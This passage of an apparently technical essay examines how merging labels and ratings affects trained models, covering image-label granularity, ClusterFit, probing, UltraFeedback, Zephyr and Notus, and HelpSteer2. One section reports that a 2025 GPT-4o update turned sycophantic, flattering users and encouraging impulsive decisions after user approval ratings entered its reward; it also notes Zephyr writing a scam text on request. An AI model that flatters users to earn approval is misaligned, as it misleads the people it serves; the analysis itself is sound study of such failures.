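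Nguyen and Kornblith found a narrower benefit on different kinds of images. They pretrained networks on either broad classes or their subclasses, then clustered the activations for photographs of flowers, land seen from above, cars, and cat and dog breeds. Subclass labels made the clusters substantially purer for the pets but only slightly purer for the other images. Of the 37 pet breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. The subclass labels seem to have helped mainly with distinctions close to those the networks had been trained to make.

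Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show that fine labels can make a network worse at a coarse task. They trained small networks either directly on two broad classes or on the subclasses, adding up the subclass probabilities afterwards. Fine labels tended to help when there was little data relative to the number of network parameters, and to hurt when there was more. The effect also depended on how the subclasses were grouped. Fine labels never helped when the task was to separate animals from vehicles, which doesn't require telling cats from dogs. They consistently helped when each broad class mixed animals and vehicles, as with cats and trucks against dogs and cars, because the boundaries between subclasses were then also boundaries between the broad classes. Hong and colleagues' much larger networks may have benefited even with natural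 categories because they had spare capacity, but Pirovano and colleagues did not test such networks.

Coarse labels can also produce better representations for some purposes. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, divided the ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 classes. They found the directions in which a pretrained network's features varied most and split the images at the median along each direction, so three splits gave eight classes. They then trained networks from scratch on these classes and compared them with an otherwise identical network trained on the usual 1,000 classes.

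Mehta and Bonner correlated the similarities between objects in each network with those implied by 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. A network trained on eight classes matched the judgements better than the 1,000-class network did for 82% of 1,854 kinds of object. It was also at least as similar to brain activity in higher visual areas as the 1,000-class network was. Training on classes based on raw pixels, however, led to lower similarity to brain activity than no training.

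The measure gives a lot of weight to broad divisions, such as animals against vehicles, so a network trained on eight labels could score well while confusing dog breeds. The best labels also came from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, so they carried over some of what CLIP had learned. But eight hand-made classes, based on whether something is natural, whether it is large and whether it is found indoors, also beat the 1,000 classes on human judgements. Keeping only the main directions of variation in the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the result, so the coarse-trained network is not just a less detailed version of the fine-trained one.

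### Removing information with ClusterFit

Researchers sometimes discard part of a training target on purpose. In *ClusterFit* (2019), Yan, Misra and colleagues started with a network trained to predict hashtags for a billion social-media images. Hashtags are a poor guide to what a picture shows. For example, #apple can mean a fruit or a company. The team grouped images by running k-means on the network's features, then trained a new network from scratch to predict each image's cluster. To compare the two networks, they froze each one and trained linear classifiers on its features for several other tasks. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

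| Test dataset | 1,500 hashtags | Hashtags, trained twice as long | 1,500 clusters | 15,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 78.0 | 78.8 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet, 9,000 classes | 32.9 | 34.1 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| Places | 51.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| iNaturalist | 43.9 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 49.7 |

With 15,000 clusters, accuracy improved on every dataset except the first, whose classes the hashtags had been chosen to match. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to the clustering, which discards information specific to the hashtags and keeps what makes pictures look alike. Clustering can be only part of the explanation. On the two most detailed datasets, 1,500 clusters, the same as the number of hashtags, brought little or no gain, so most of the improvement there came from using finer classes.

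A test with deliberately wrong labels supports the idea of removal more directly. Yan and colleagues replaced a share of ImageNet's labels with random ones before training the first network. The second network's advantage over the first grew with this share. When at least half the labels were wrong, the second network did better even on the original 1,000 classes. K-means groups images by their features, so one mislabeled image has little influence on the new target.

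ClusterFit also applied its method to networks trained on puzzles, such as working out how far an image had been rotated. Before the method was applied, the last layer of these networks was less useful for recognising objects than the layer before it, by about 9 points in one comparison. Afterwards, the last layer was about 1 point better than the layer before it. As with HuBERT, the last layers seem to adapt most closely to the training target.

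*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers with different degrees of neural collapse in a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed layer had a lower error on those classes, 12.6% against 15.5%, but a much higher average error on eight other datasets, 66.4% against 41.9%. The layers also differ in position, so collapse may not explain the whole gap.

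### Information present and information used

In the example with merged classes 100 units apart, a fully aligned output layer responds only to position along the line between their centres, so moving an image's activations from the airplane side to the dog side doesn't change the answer. A probe on the last layer would still find the difference, although the target never rewarded the network for reporting it. Earlier layers may well have needed to recognise dogs to produce the answer "airplane or dog", so whether a network uses some information can depend on the layer.

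To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, keeps a set of activations for each, and computes its answer from an extra set called the CLS token. Huang and Chang copied activations from the network's run on an image with two shapes into the same place in its run on an image with one.

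In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single shape's patch more than 90% of the time, but copying that patch did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on these patches, yet copying one could change the answer from one to two. The probe could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the network moves the count from the patches to the CLS token in the middle layers, after which the patches no longer affect the answer. They studied a single network on 20 pairs of simple images, so their results show that the two tests can disagree, but not how often.

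Language models show the same gap for broad categories. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered a word's category from the activations of all four models it examined. Changing the activations along the directions it found influenced word predictions fairly strongly in most cases, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises earlier work that deleted the information a probe relies on and measured the effect on the model's performance. The probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much performance depended on that information.

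A probe can also succeed for reasons largely unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that responds to how common a word is. Control tasks, covered in a later section, help detect such cases.

A failed probe also doesn't show that the information was missing from the input. Bicycles and motorcycles look different in photographs, but the network trained on CIFAR-100's official groups mixed them together in its last layer. A researcher who only clusters the activations may also miss a distinction that a probe would find, since Nguyen and Kornblith found that the layers with the most accurate linear probes did not always have the clearest clusters.

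## UltraFeedback: four ratings reduced to one preferred answer

The image researchers could check the effect of merging because the original labels still existed. UltraFeedback, an open dataset for training chatbots, also includes the ratings behind every label. Two teams used different rules to turn these ratings into preference pairs, and their preferred answers differed for about half of the prompts. Chatbots trained on the two sets of pairs, but otherwise in the same way, scored almost the same on two standard chat tests.

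### How GPT-4 rated the answers

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Each prompt was answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4. To make the answers more varied, they also told each model to follow a randomly chosen principle, such as being truthful.

GPT-4 then judged all 255,864 answers in two ways. In the first, it was given the four answers to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each grade. (Truthfulness means getting the facts right, and honesty means admitting uncertainty.) In the second, it took one answer at a time, wrote a critique with advice on improving the answer, and gave it an overall score of up to 10.

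GPT-4 gave the overall score in response to a different request, without seeing the competing answers, so the score is not a summary of the four ratings. Someone who needs a single number for each answer can use either the overall score or the average of the four ratings, and both seem reasonable before one looks at the data.

Many of the answers are also hard to rank. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with a student 60% of the time on average, where guessing would give 33%. When there is so little agreement about which answer is better, two sensible rules will often produce different winners.

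### From twenty scores to one pair

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used UltraFeedback to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot of the same name. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on about 200,000 example conversations and then applied DPO. Because DPO needs pairs, they marked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They picked the rejected answer at random, rather than always using the lowest-scoring one, to make the pairs more varied and more difficult.

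The Zephyr paper describes the preferred answer as the one with the highest mean score. But according to Argilla, a data-annotation company that examined the published pairs, Zephyr's data used the overall score from the critiques.

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and gets four answers. Answer A is detailed and confident but gets one fact wrong. B is nearly as detailed, with the uncertain points marked. C is correct but very short, and D is mostly off topic.

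| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 4 |

Choosing by overall score gives A, choosing by the mean gives B, and putting truthfulness first gives C. All three rules use the same twenty scores from the same judge.

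The random choice of the rejected answer also affects what the chatbot learns. If A is chosen and D rejected, it learns an uncontroversial preference for a useful answer over an irrelevant one. If C is rejected instead, it learns to prefer a detailed answer with a mistake to a short one with no mistakes, and nothing in the finished pair distinguishes this case from the first.

Some of the lost information can be kept. When Cui and colleagues trained their own reward model, they made 340,025 pairs from the same prompts, more than five per prompt, and included the size of each gap in the loss:

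loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here r is the reward model's score, σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and m grows with the gap between the two answers' ratings. The larger that gap, the more the preferred answer's score has to exceed the other's. Zephyr's pairs don't include m, so a rating difference of one point counts the same as a difference of eight.

### Bad answers with a score of 10

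Argilla found a fault in the overall scores when its staff sorted the chosen answers by score and noticed that some of the highest-scoring ones were poor. GPT-4's critiques of these answers were very negative, although their overall score was usually 10. The staff soon found hundreds of such cases, narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, and reported it to the developers of UltraFeedback and Zephyr. The critiques made the fault easy to recognise, whereas someone who had only the finished pairs would have seen some strange preferences but no sign that GPT-4 had disliked the chosen answers.

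While the dataset was awaiting repair, Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the mean of the four ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases. The fault affected only 2,000 examples, equal to about 3% of the number of prompts, so most of the changes came from replacing one defensible score with another, including cases where two answers were tied or nearly tied.

The two datasets can also have different chosen answers for a prompt without contradicting each other. Suppose the overall score picks A and the mean picks B. The datasets contradict each other only if one has A chosen over B and the other has B chosen over A. If both draw the rejected answer at random from the remaining three, this happens for one in nine of the prompts where the chosen answers differ, or about 6% of all prompts. In the other cases the two pairs are compatible, for example A over D in one and B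 over C in the other.

### Notus and Zephyr

Argilla trained a new chatbot, Notus, on the rebuilt pairs, using Zephyr's recipe and the same fine-tuned starting model. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the two chatbots therefore differ only in their preference data. The table gives their scores.

| Test | What it measures | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | How often GPT-4 prefers the answer to one from an older model (%) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
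| MT-Bench | GPT-4's rating of two-turn conversations (1 to 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| ARC | Science questions (%) | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects (%) | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics (%) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions (%) | 57.45 | 54.37 |

Argilla presented Notus as having overtaken both Zephyr and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AlpacaEval, which has 805 questions. Notus led Zephyr by 0.82 points, or about seven questions, and Claude 2, which scored 91.36, by half a question. The lead over Zephyr is smaller than the standard error of 1.03 points that Tunstall and colleagues give for Zephyr's score. The relabelling therefore made no detectable difference on the two chat tests.

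One reason is that preference training had only a moderate effect on these tests. Before DPO, a model fine-tuned in the same way as Zephyr's starting point scored 85.65 on AlpacaEval and 6.64 on MT-Bench. The preference stage therefore added about 5 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on MT-Bench, and changing half of the chosen answers could hardly have shifted more than part of that gain. Zephyr learned to rank its training pairs almost perfectly, so weak learning is not the explanation.

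Another reason is that GPT-4 produced the scores behind both sets of labels and also judged both chat tests. If GPT-4 tends to give long or confident answers higher scores, both rules pass on some of that preference and both tests reward it. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models trained on its own output, as well as wordy answers that may be wrong. Changing the judge can shift a win rate by much more than the gap between Notus and Zephyr. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the same answers from one of their chatbots won 78.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons when three people judged by majority vote, 83.9% when GPT-4 judged and 95.1% when Claude 3 Sonnet judged, though on fewer than a hundred questions.

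Near-equal scores therefore don't show that the two chatbots behave alike. The mean rating counts honesty and truthfulness separately, which would encourage Notus to admit uncertainty. Notus might do so more often than Zephyr and still win about as many comparisons. Finding out would require testing how often each model admits uncertainty.

TruthfulQA shows the largest gap in the table, in Zephyr's favour, but it is not such a test because UltraFeedback includes every TruthfulQA question. Cui and colleagues had searched for overlap with only three test sets, one of them AlpacaEval, and removed the 48 matches they found. Argilla learned about the TruthfulQA questions after training Notus and warned that neither chatbot's score was likely to be accurate. Both chatbots had been trained on the questions, and part of the gap may come from which answers each rule had marked as chosen.

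### Overall scores and mean ratings in other models

Two further comparisons suggest that the mean is slightly better. Cui and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of score and tested how often they predicted which of two answers people preferred. On three of the four test sets, the results were within a percentage point. On the fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on mean ratings was right 65.2% of the time, and the model trained on overall scores was right 62.0% of the time. WebGPT is the most informative test set because the training mix included data from the sources of the other three. Those sources supplied more than half of the training pairs, whichever score was used for UltraFeedback.

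Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. Rating separate aspects may be more precise than giving one overall score, and seeing four answers together may keep GPT-4's standards consistent. Their experiment changed both at once, so we can't separate their effects. The faulty scores of 10 could be a third explanation if they were still in the data. The next section covers HelpSteer2, which allows a comparison of rating formats on the same answers.

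Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared how the two scores affect a finished chatbot in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each version of UltraFeedback and averaged the results across 11 benchmarks.

| Training data | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Coding | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 44.2 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
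| UltraFeedback, overall score | 51.1 | 67.6 | 46.5 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, mean of ratings | 52.8 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 (volunteers' votes) | 50.7 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

Switching from the overall score to the mean added 0.7 points, while the whole preference stage added about 4. On TruthfulQA, the mean did better by 1.7 points, whereas Notus had scored 3.1 points below Zephyr. A real effect of the rule should not change sign so easily, so neither difference is good evidence of how the rule affects truthfulness.

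Some preference data does have a large effect on scores from the same benchmarks. In the last row of the table, training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered the safety score by more than 30 points. Benchmark scores can therefore fail to reflect the difference between two ways of merging GPT-4's ratings, yet still change when the prompts, answers and judges are different.

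### Choosing the rejected answer

Benchmark scores can also change with the rule used to construct the pairs, even when the prompts and the judge stay the same. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts from 30 models. They paired the answers using several rules and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting set with DPO. They also trained a reward model on each set and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows the change from the starting model in percentage points.

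| How each pair was formed | AlpacaEval 2 | Instruction-following | Mean of four chatbot tests | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers, better one chosen | +7.7 | +2.8 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four random answers over another of the four | +7.2 | −0.1 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Best of all 30 answers over the worst | +28.9 | −1.6 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Answer of a large Qwen model over that of a tiny one | +31.6 | +4.7 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

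Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as larger than chance if it is at least 0.8 points on the chatbot tests or 2 points on RewardBench 2. By that standard, Zephyr's rule (second row) did slightly worse than taking two random answers, even though it needs twice as many ratings. Pairing the best answer with the worst tripled the average gain, and most of the increase came from AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA.

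The best-over-worst rule searches all 30 answers instead of four, so it finds both a better chosen answer and a worse rejected one. But two other methods, which tended to pair strong answers with each other, gained only 1.6 and 2.3 points, so the distance between the two answers seems to matter more than the quality of the chosen one. This fits the result for Notus, since replacing one top-rated answer with another would usually barely change the distance from a random third answer.

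The last rule uses no ratings and assumes that the larger model wrote the better answer. It produced the best chatbot in the table, as measured by AlpacaEval 2, but by far the worst reward model, as measured by RewardBench 2.

### A safety scorer that disagrees with the labels

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether UltraFeedback's labels measure quality in general or one particular balance between values. It re-scored 500 random pairs with existing reward models and counted how often each model gave the chosen answer the higher score. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model trained without UltraFeedback, agreed with the labels on 73.0% of the pairs, and ArmoRM, another general model, agreed on 74.6%. But the part of ArmoRM that scores safety agreed on only 45.2%, significantly less than half (p = 0.033).

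The paper describes this as consistent with a built-in trade-off, in which the labels favour helpfulness over safety when the two conflict. Choosing a single preferred answer does require settling such conflicts. But merging UltraFeedback's four ratings can't have removed safety, because it wasn't one of them. Cui and colleagues left it out earlier, when they decided what GPT-4 should rate. Combining the ratings differently could bring safety back only to the extent that GPT-4 had already given harmful answers lower scores on any of the four.

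UltraFeedback also didn't deliberately include conversations about safety. Most prompts presumably resemble the question about rice, where both answers are harmless, so a good safety scorer would have little reason to prefer either. If it guessed on all such pairs, agreement would fall to 45.2% only if nearly one pair in ten involved a real conflict in which the label favored the less safe answer. That seems high for this dataset, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to just under 50%, and at the upper end, fewer than one such conflict in a hundred pairs would be enough.

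The safety scorer may instead work poorly on ordinary prompts. It was trained on BeaverTails, a separate collection of safety judgements, and might have learned to score short or cautious answers higher. On a question about rice or algebra, it would then tend to give the less informative answer a higher score, while GPT-4 rated the fuller one higher. Agreement would fall below 50% without any conflict of values.

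ArmoRM's design gives this explanation some support. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a model that scores an answer on separate objectives, including honesty, wordiness and safety, and a second network that selects which of them count based on the context. Using the safety score alone on every prompt bypasses that second network. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, reports that only one of ArmoRM's 19 separate scores predicted human preferences better than chance on one dataset, while 17 or 18 did on two others. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post, so it is only weak evidence that these scores transfer badly.

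Ivison and colleagues' results are also evidence against a strong preference for unsafe answers in the UltraFeedback labels. If the labels regularly favored such answers, training on them should have made Tülu 2 less safe, but its safety score barely changed. Training on the Chatbot Arena data made scores on the same tests collapse. Zephyr did write a scam text message when asked, but so did the model before DPO, so that example isn't evidence of a problem with the labels.

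The 45.2% is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off between values, because poor transfer explains it at least as well. To tell the two apart, we would need to compare prompts that raise a safety issue with prompts that don't. A trade-off should produce disagreement mainly on the safety prompts, while a general preference for short answers should produce it on both. We don't need re-scoring to know that these labels don't measure safety, because nobody asked GPT-4 to rate it. UltraFeedback used a single rater, and a later section covers the further problems of pooling raters who disagree.

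### User feedback in the GPT-4o update

Developers also combine signals when training a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The signals and their relative weights determine which answers the training reinforces.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

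In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from predicted user ratings, and a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings carry 20% of the weight and the main signal carries 80%, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If user ratings carry 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, or an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI says only that they probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

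The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared tests, including tests of behaviour. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

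The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained partly to earn users' approval was likely to do well on those ratings whether it had become more useful or only more flattering. The testers' impressions were less tied to the new reward and proved a better warning. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

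## HelpSteer2: the same answers rated, compared and filtered

GPT-4's two kinds of score for UltraFeedback came from different requests, so a difference between them could have several causes. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset comes closer to a controlled comparison because the same people judged the same answers in two formats. They rated each answer separately, then said which answer in each pair they preferred and by how much. A reward model can learn from either format.

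### Ratings and forced comparisons

The dataset has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) released the ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added the comparisons.

Three annotators judged each pair, and one or two more joined when the first three disagreed. Each annotator rated both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six verdicts, from −3 (the first answer is much better) through −1 and 1 (one answer is slightly better) to 3 (the second answer is much better). A seventh option covered pairs in which both answers were too bad to compare. Annotators could not declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look for small differences. If two answers seemed otherwise equal, annotators were supposed to prefer the shorter one.

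Ratings and comparisons mostly agree. The final preference correlates at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, which is partly to be expected because annotators made the comparison just after giving the ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture finer distinctions than ratings do. For example, two answers can both deserve a 3 even though one is slightly better.

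The rule about shorter answers could also explain some of these cases. If three annotators see no difference and all follow the guidelines, they all choose the shorter answer, which looks like a unanimous slight preference. The average lengths of trained chatbots' answers give mixed evidence on this. A model trained with DPO on the comparisons wrote 1,502 characters per answer on average, compared with 1,609 after training on pairs derived from the ratings and 1,729 before either. But the same chatbot's answers grew to about 2,200 characters after reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model, which was trained on both ratings and comparisons.

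### From votes to labels

Wang and colleagues turned the votes into one label per pair by keeping the three most similar votes, averaging them and rounding the average to the nearest whole number. They dropped a pair if the three votes were spread over more than two points, or if the average rounded to zero. The table shows these rules applied to four sets of votes, of which the second and third are Wang and colleagues' examples.

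| Votes | Three most similar | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | Second answer slightly better |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | −0.33 | Dropped, rounds to zero |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 1.33 | Dropped, spread of 4 |
| −3, −3, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Second answer slightly better |

In the second row, two of three annotators preferred the first answer, so a majority vote would have kept the pair. In the last row, the votes of the two annotators who found the first answer much better don't affect the label. The average of all five votes is −0.6, which rounds to −1 and would have made the first answer the winner. Such extreme splits are probably rare, but the procedure can discard a pair over a mild disagreement while keeping another whose label doesn't reflect a severe one.

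The limit on spread removed 10% of the pairs, and 22% of the remaining ones were dropped because they rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original set.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' votes on the same pair) / (average squared difference between votes matched at random)

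A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical votes. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes, 0.843 after the limit on spread and 0.878 after the removal of zeros. Wang and colleagues describe the final figure as a sign of good reliability.

Most of this increase follows from the selection. The scale has no zero, and −1 and 1 are already two points apart, so they are the only votes on opposite sides that can pass the limit on spread. The mean of three votes that mix −1 and 1 always rounds to zero, which excludes the pair. The retained votes for every pair in the final dataset therefore favour the same answer, and the annotators can differ only about how much better it is.

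Even random votes would appear to agree after this filtering. Suppose three annotators ignore the answers and each pick one of the six verdicts at random. All three prefer the same answer a quarter of the time. If we keep only those cases, kappa is 0.86 when −1 and 1 count as two steps apart and 0.77 when they count as one, which is almost as high as for the real votes. The real votes are far from random, since about 70% of the pairs survived the filter, but the raw kappa of 0.489 is a much better guide to how far people agree about these answers.

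The filter helped on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. Wang and colleagues' best training recipe scored 93.7 with the filtered data. The score fell to 92.7 when they included pairs with a wide spread of votes, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the votes instead of the closest three. But many RewardBench questions compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, or a refusal with a dangerous reply, so they suit a model trained on clear-cut cases. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles pairs on which people disagree.

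### Three ways to use the strength of a preference

A model trained on ratings predicts each answer's rating, and its loss is the squared error. For comparisons, Wang and colleagues tried three losses. Here d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability:

regular loss = −log σ(d)

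margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(d)

The regular loss does not take into account how strong a preference is. The margin loss, which UltraFeedback's developers also used for their reward model, requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a strong preference two or three times in the training data. The table compares the three losses on four predictions.

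| Predicted gap d | Annotators' verdict on the chosen answer | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model picks the right winner but underestimates the gap. The margin loss penalises this as heavily as picking the wrong winner in the third row.

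The choice of loss can also change which answer the reward model scores higher. Suppose the model can't distinguish between many similar pairs of a short and a long answer. Annotators find the short answer slightly better in 60% of the pairs and the long answer much better in 40%. The regular loss is lowest when the short answer scores 0.41 higher, and the margin loss when it scores 0.40 higher. The scaled loss is lowest when the long answer scores 0.69 higher, because it gives triple weight to the pairs where the long answer is much better, and together these outweigh the other 60%.

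The next table shows RewardBench results for reward models built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. The overall score averages four categories, two of which appear here.

| Training data | Loss | Overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | Squared error | 92.4 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Comparisons | Regular | 91.5 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
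| Comparisons | Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Comparisons | Scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Scaled | 93.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs derived from ratings | Scaled | 92.9 | 94.6 | 95.6 |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons are 0.3 points apart. This difference is negligible because the test has fewer than 3,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about half a point. Models trained with the regular loss, which ignores preference strength, and the margin loss, which uses it, both scored 1.2 points below the best comparison-trained model. Their overall scores match even though the regular loss did 4 points worse on safety and 3 points better on reasoning.

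These scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. The training data isn't perfectly matched either, since the ratings include pairs that the filter removed from the comparisons.

The benchmark's own labels also affect the ranking. An extended version of the best model scored 94.1 overall, just ahead of the competing model Skywork-Reward, but trailed it by 6 points in the difficult chat category. Skywork-Reward led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had chosen the right answer, but the two models were within about 2 points of each other where people had chosen it. Skywork-Reward's training data included judgements by GPT-4, which probably explains its lead.

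### Whether the format matters

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data "does not matter too much", provided that the training method uses all the information the annotators gave. The claim about format fits their results for picking the better of two answers on RewardBench. The proviso rests mainly on the advantage of the scaled loss over the regular one, and another of their experiments is evidence against it. Annotators had also written down the reasons for their preferences, and a model trained to write out these reasons before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

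The two formats also produce scores with different meanings. A model trained on helpfulness ratings gives most answers a score between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The scores of the best comparison-trained model on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

This happens because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each prompt's scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any Bradley–Terry probability. Suppose annotators rate two answers to one prompt 4 and 3, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. The ratings show that the worse answer to the first prompt is more helpful than the better answer to the second. Recording both pairs only as "slightly better" in the comparison data loses that information.

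Removing every unhelpful answer from a dataset requires a score threshold that means the same for all prompts, so only the rating-trained model is suitable. But in Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training compared each answer's score with the average of the other three, so a constant added to all four scores cancels out.

Training a chatbot directly on the labels gives different results from RewardBench. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B with DPO on each kind of pair and tested the resulting models on two benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge.

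| Preference pairs | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Comparisons | Regular | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Comparisons | Margin | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Comparisons | Scaled | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| Derived from ratings | Regular | 32.6 | 47.7 |

Here the strength of the preference made no detectable difference. Replacing the comparisons with pairs derived from the ratings lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 8 points, more than three times its standard error. The same people had judged the same answers, so the gap comes from the format and from how the team turned ratings into pairs. The test is unfair to ratings, because they can't identify a winner when two answers get the same score. But it shows that the rule for building pairs can affect a finished chatbot much more than the RewardBench scores suggest.

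### Ties and learned thresholds

Statisticians have long had ways to include ties in paired comparisons. The simplest is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces more formal models back to 1960. One of them, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, requires the better answer to be ahead by a certain amount before it wins. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives its formula, which we can rewrite in terms of the gap in scores:

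P(A beats B) = σ(gap − log ν)

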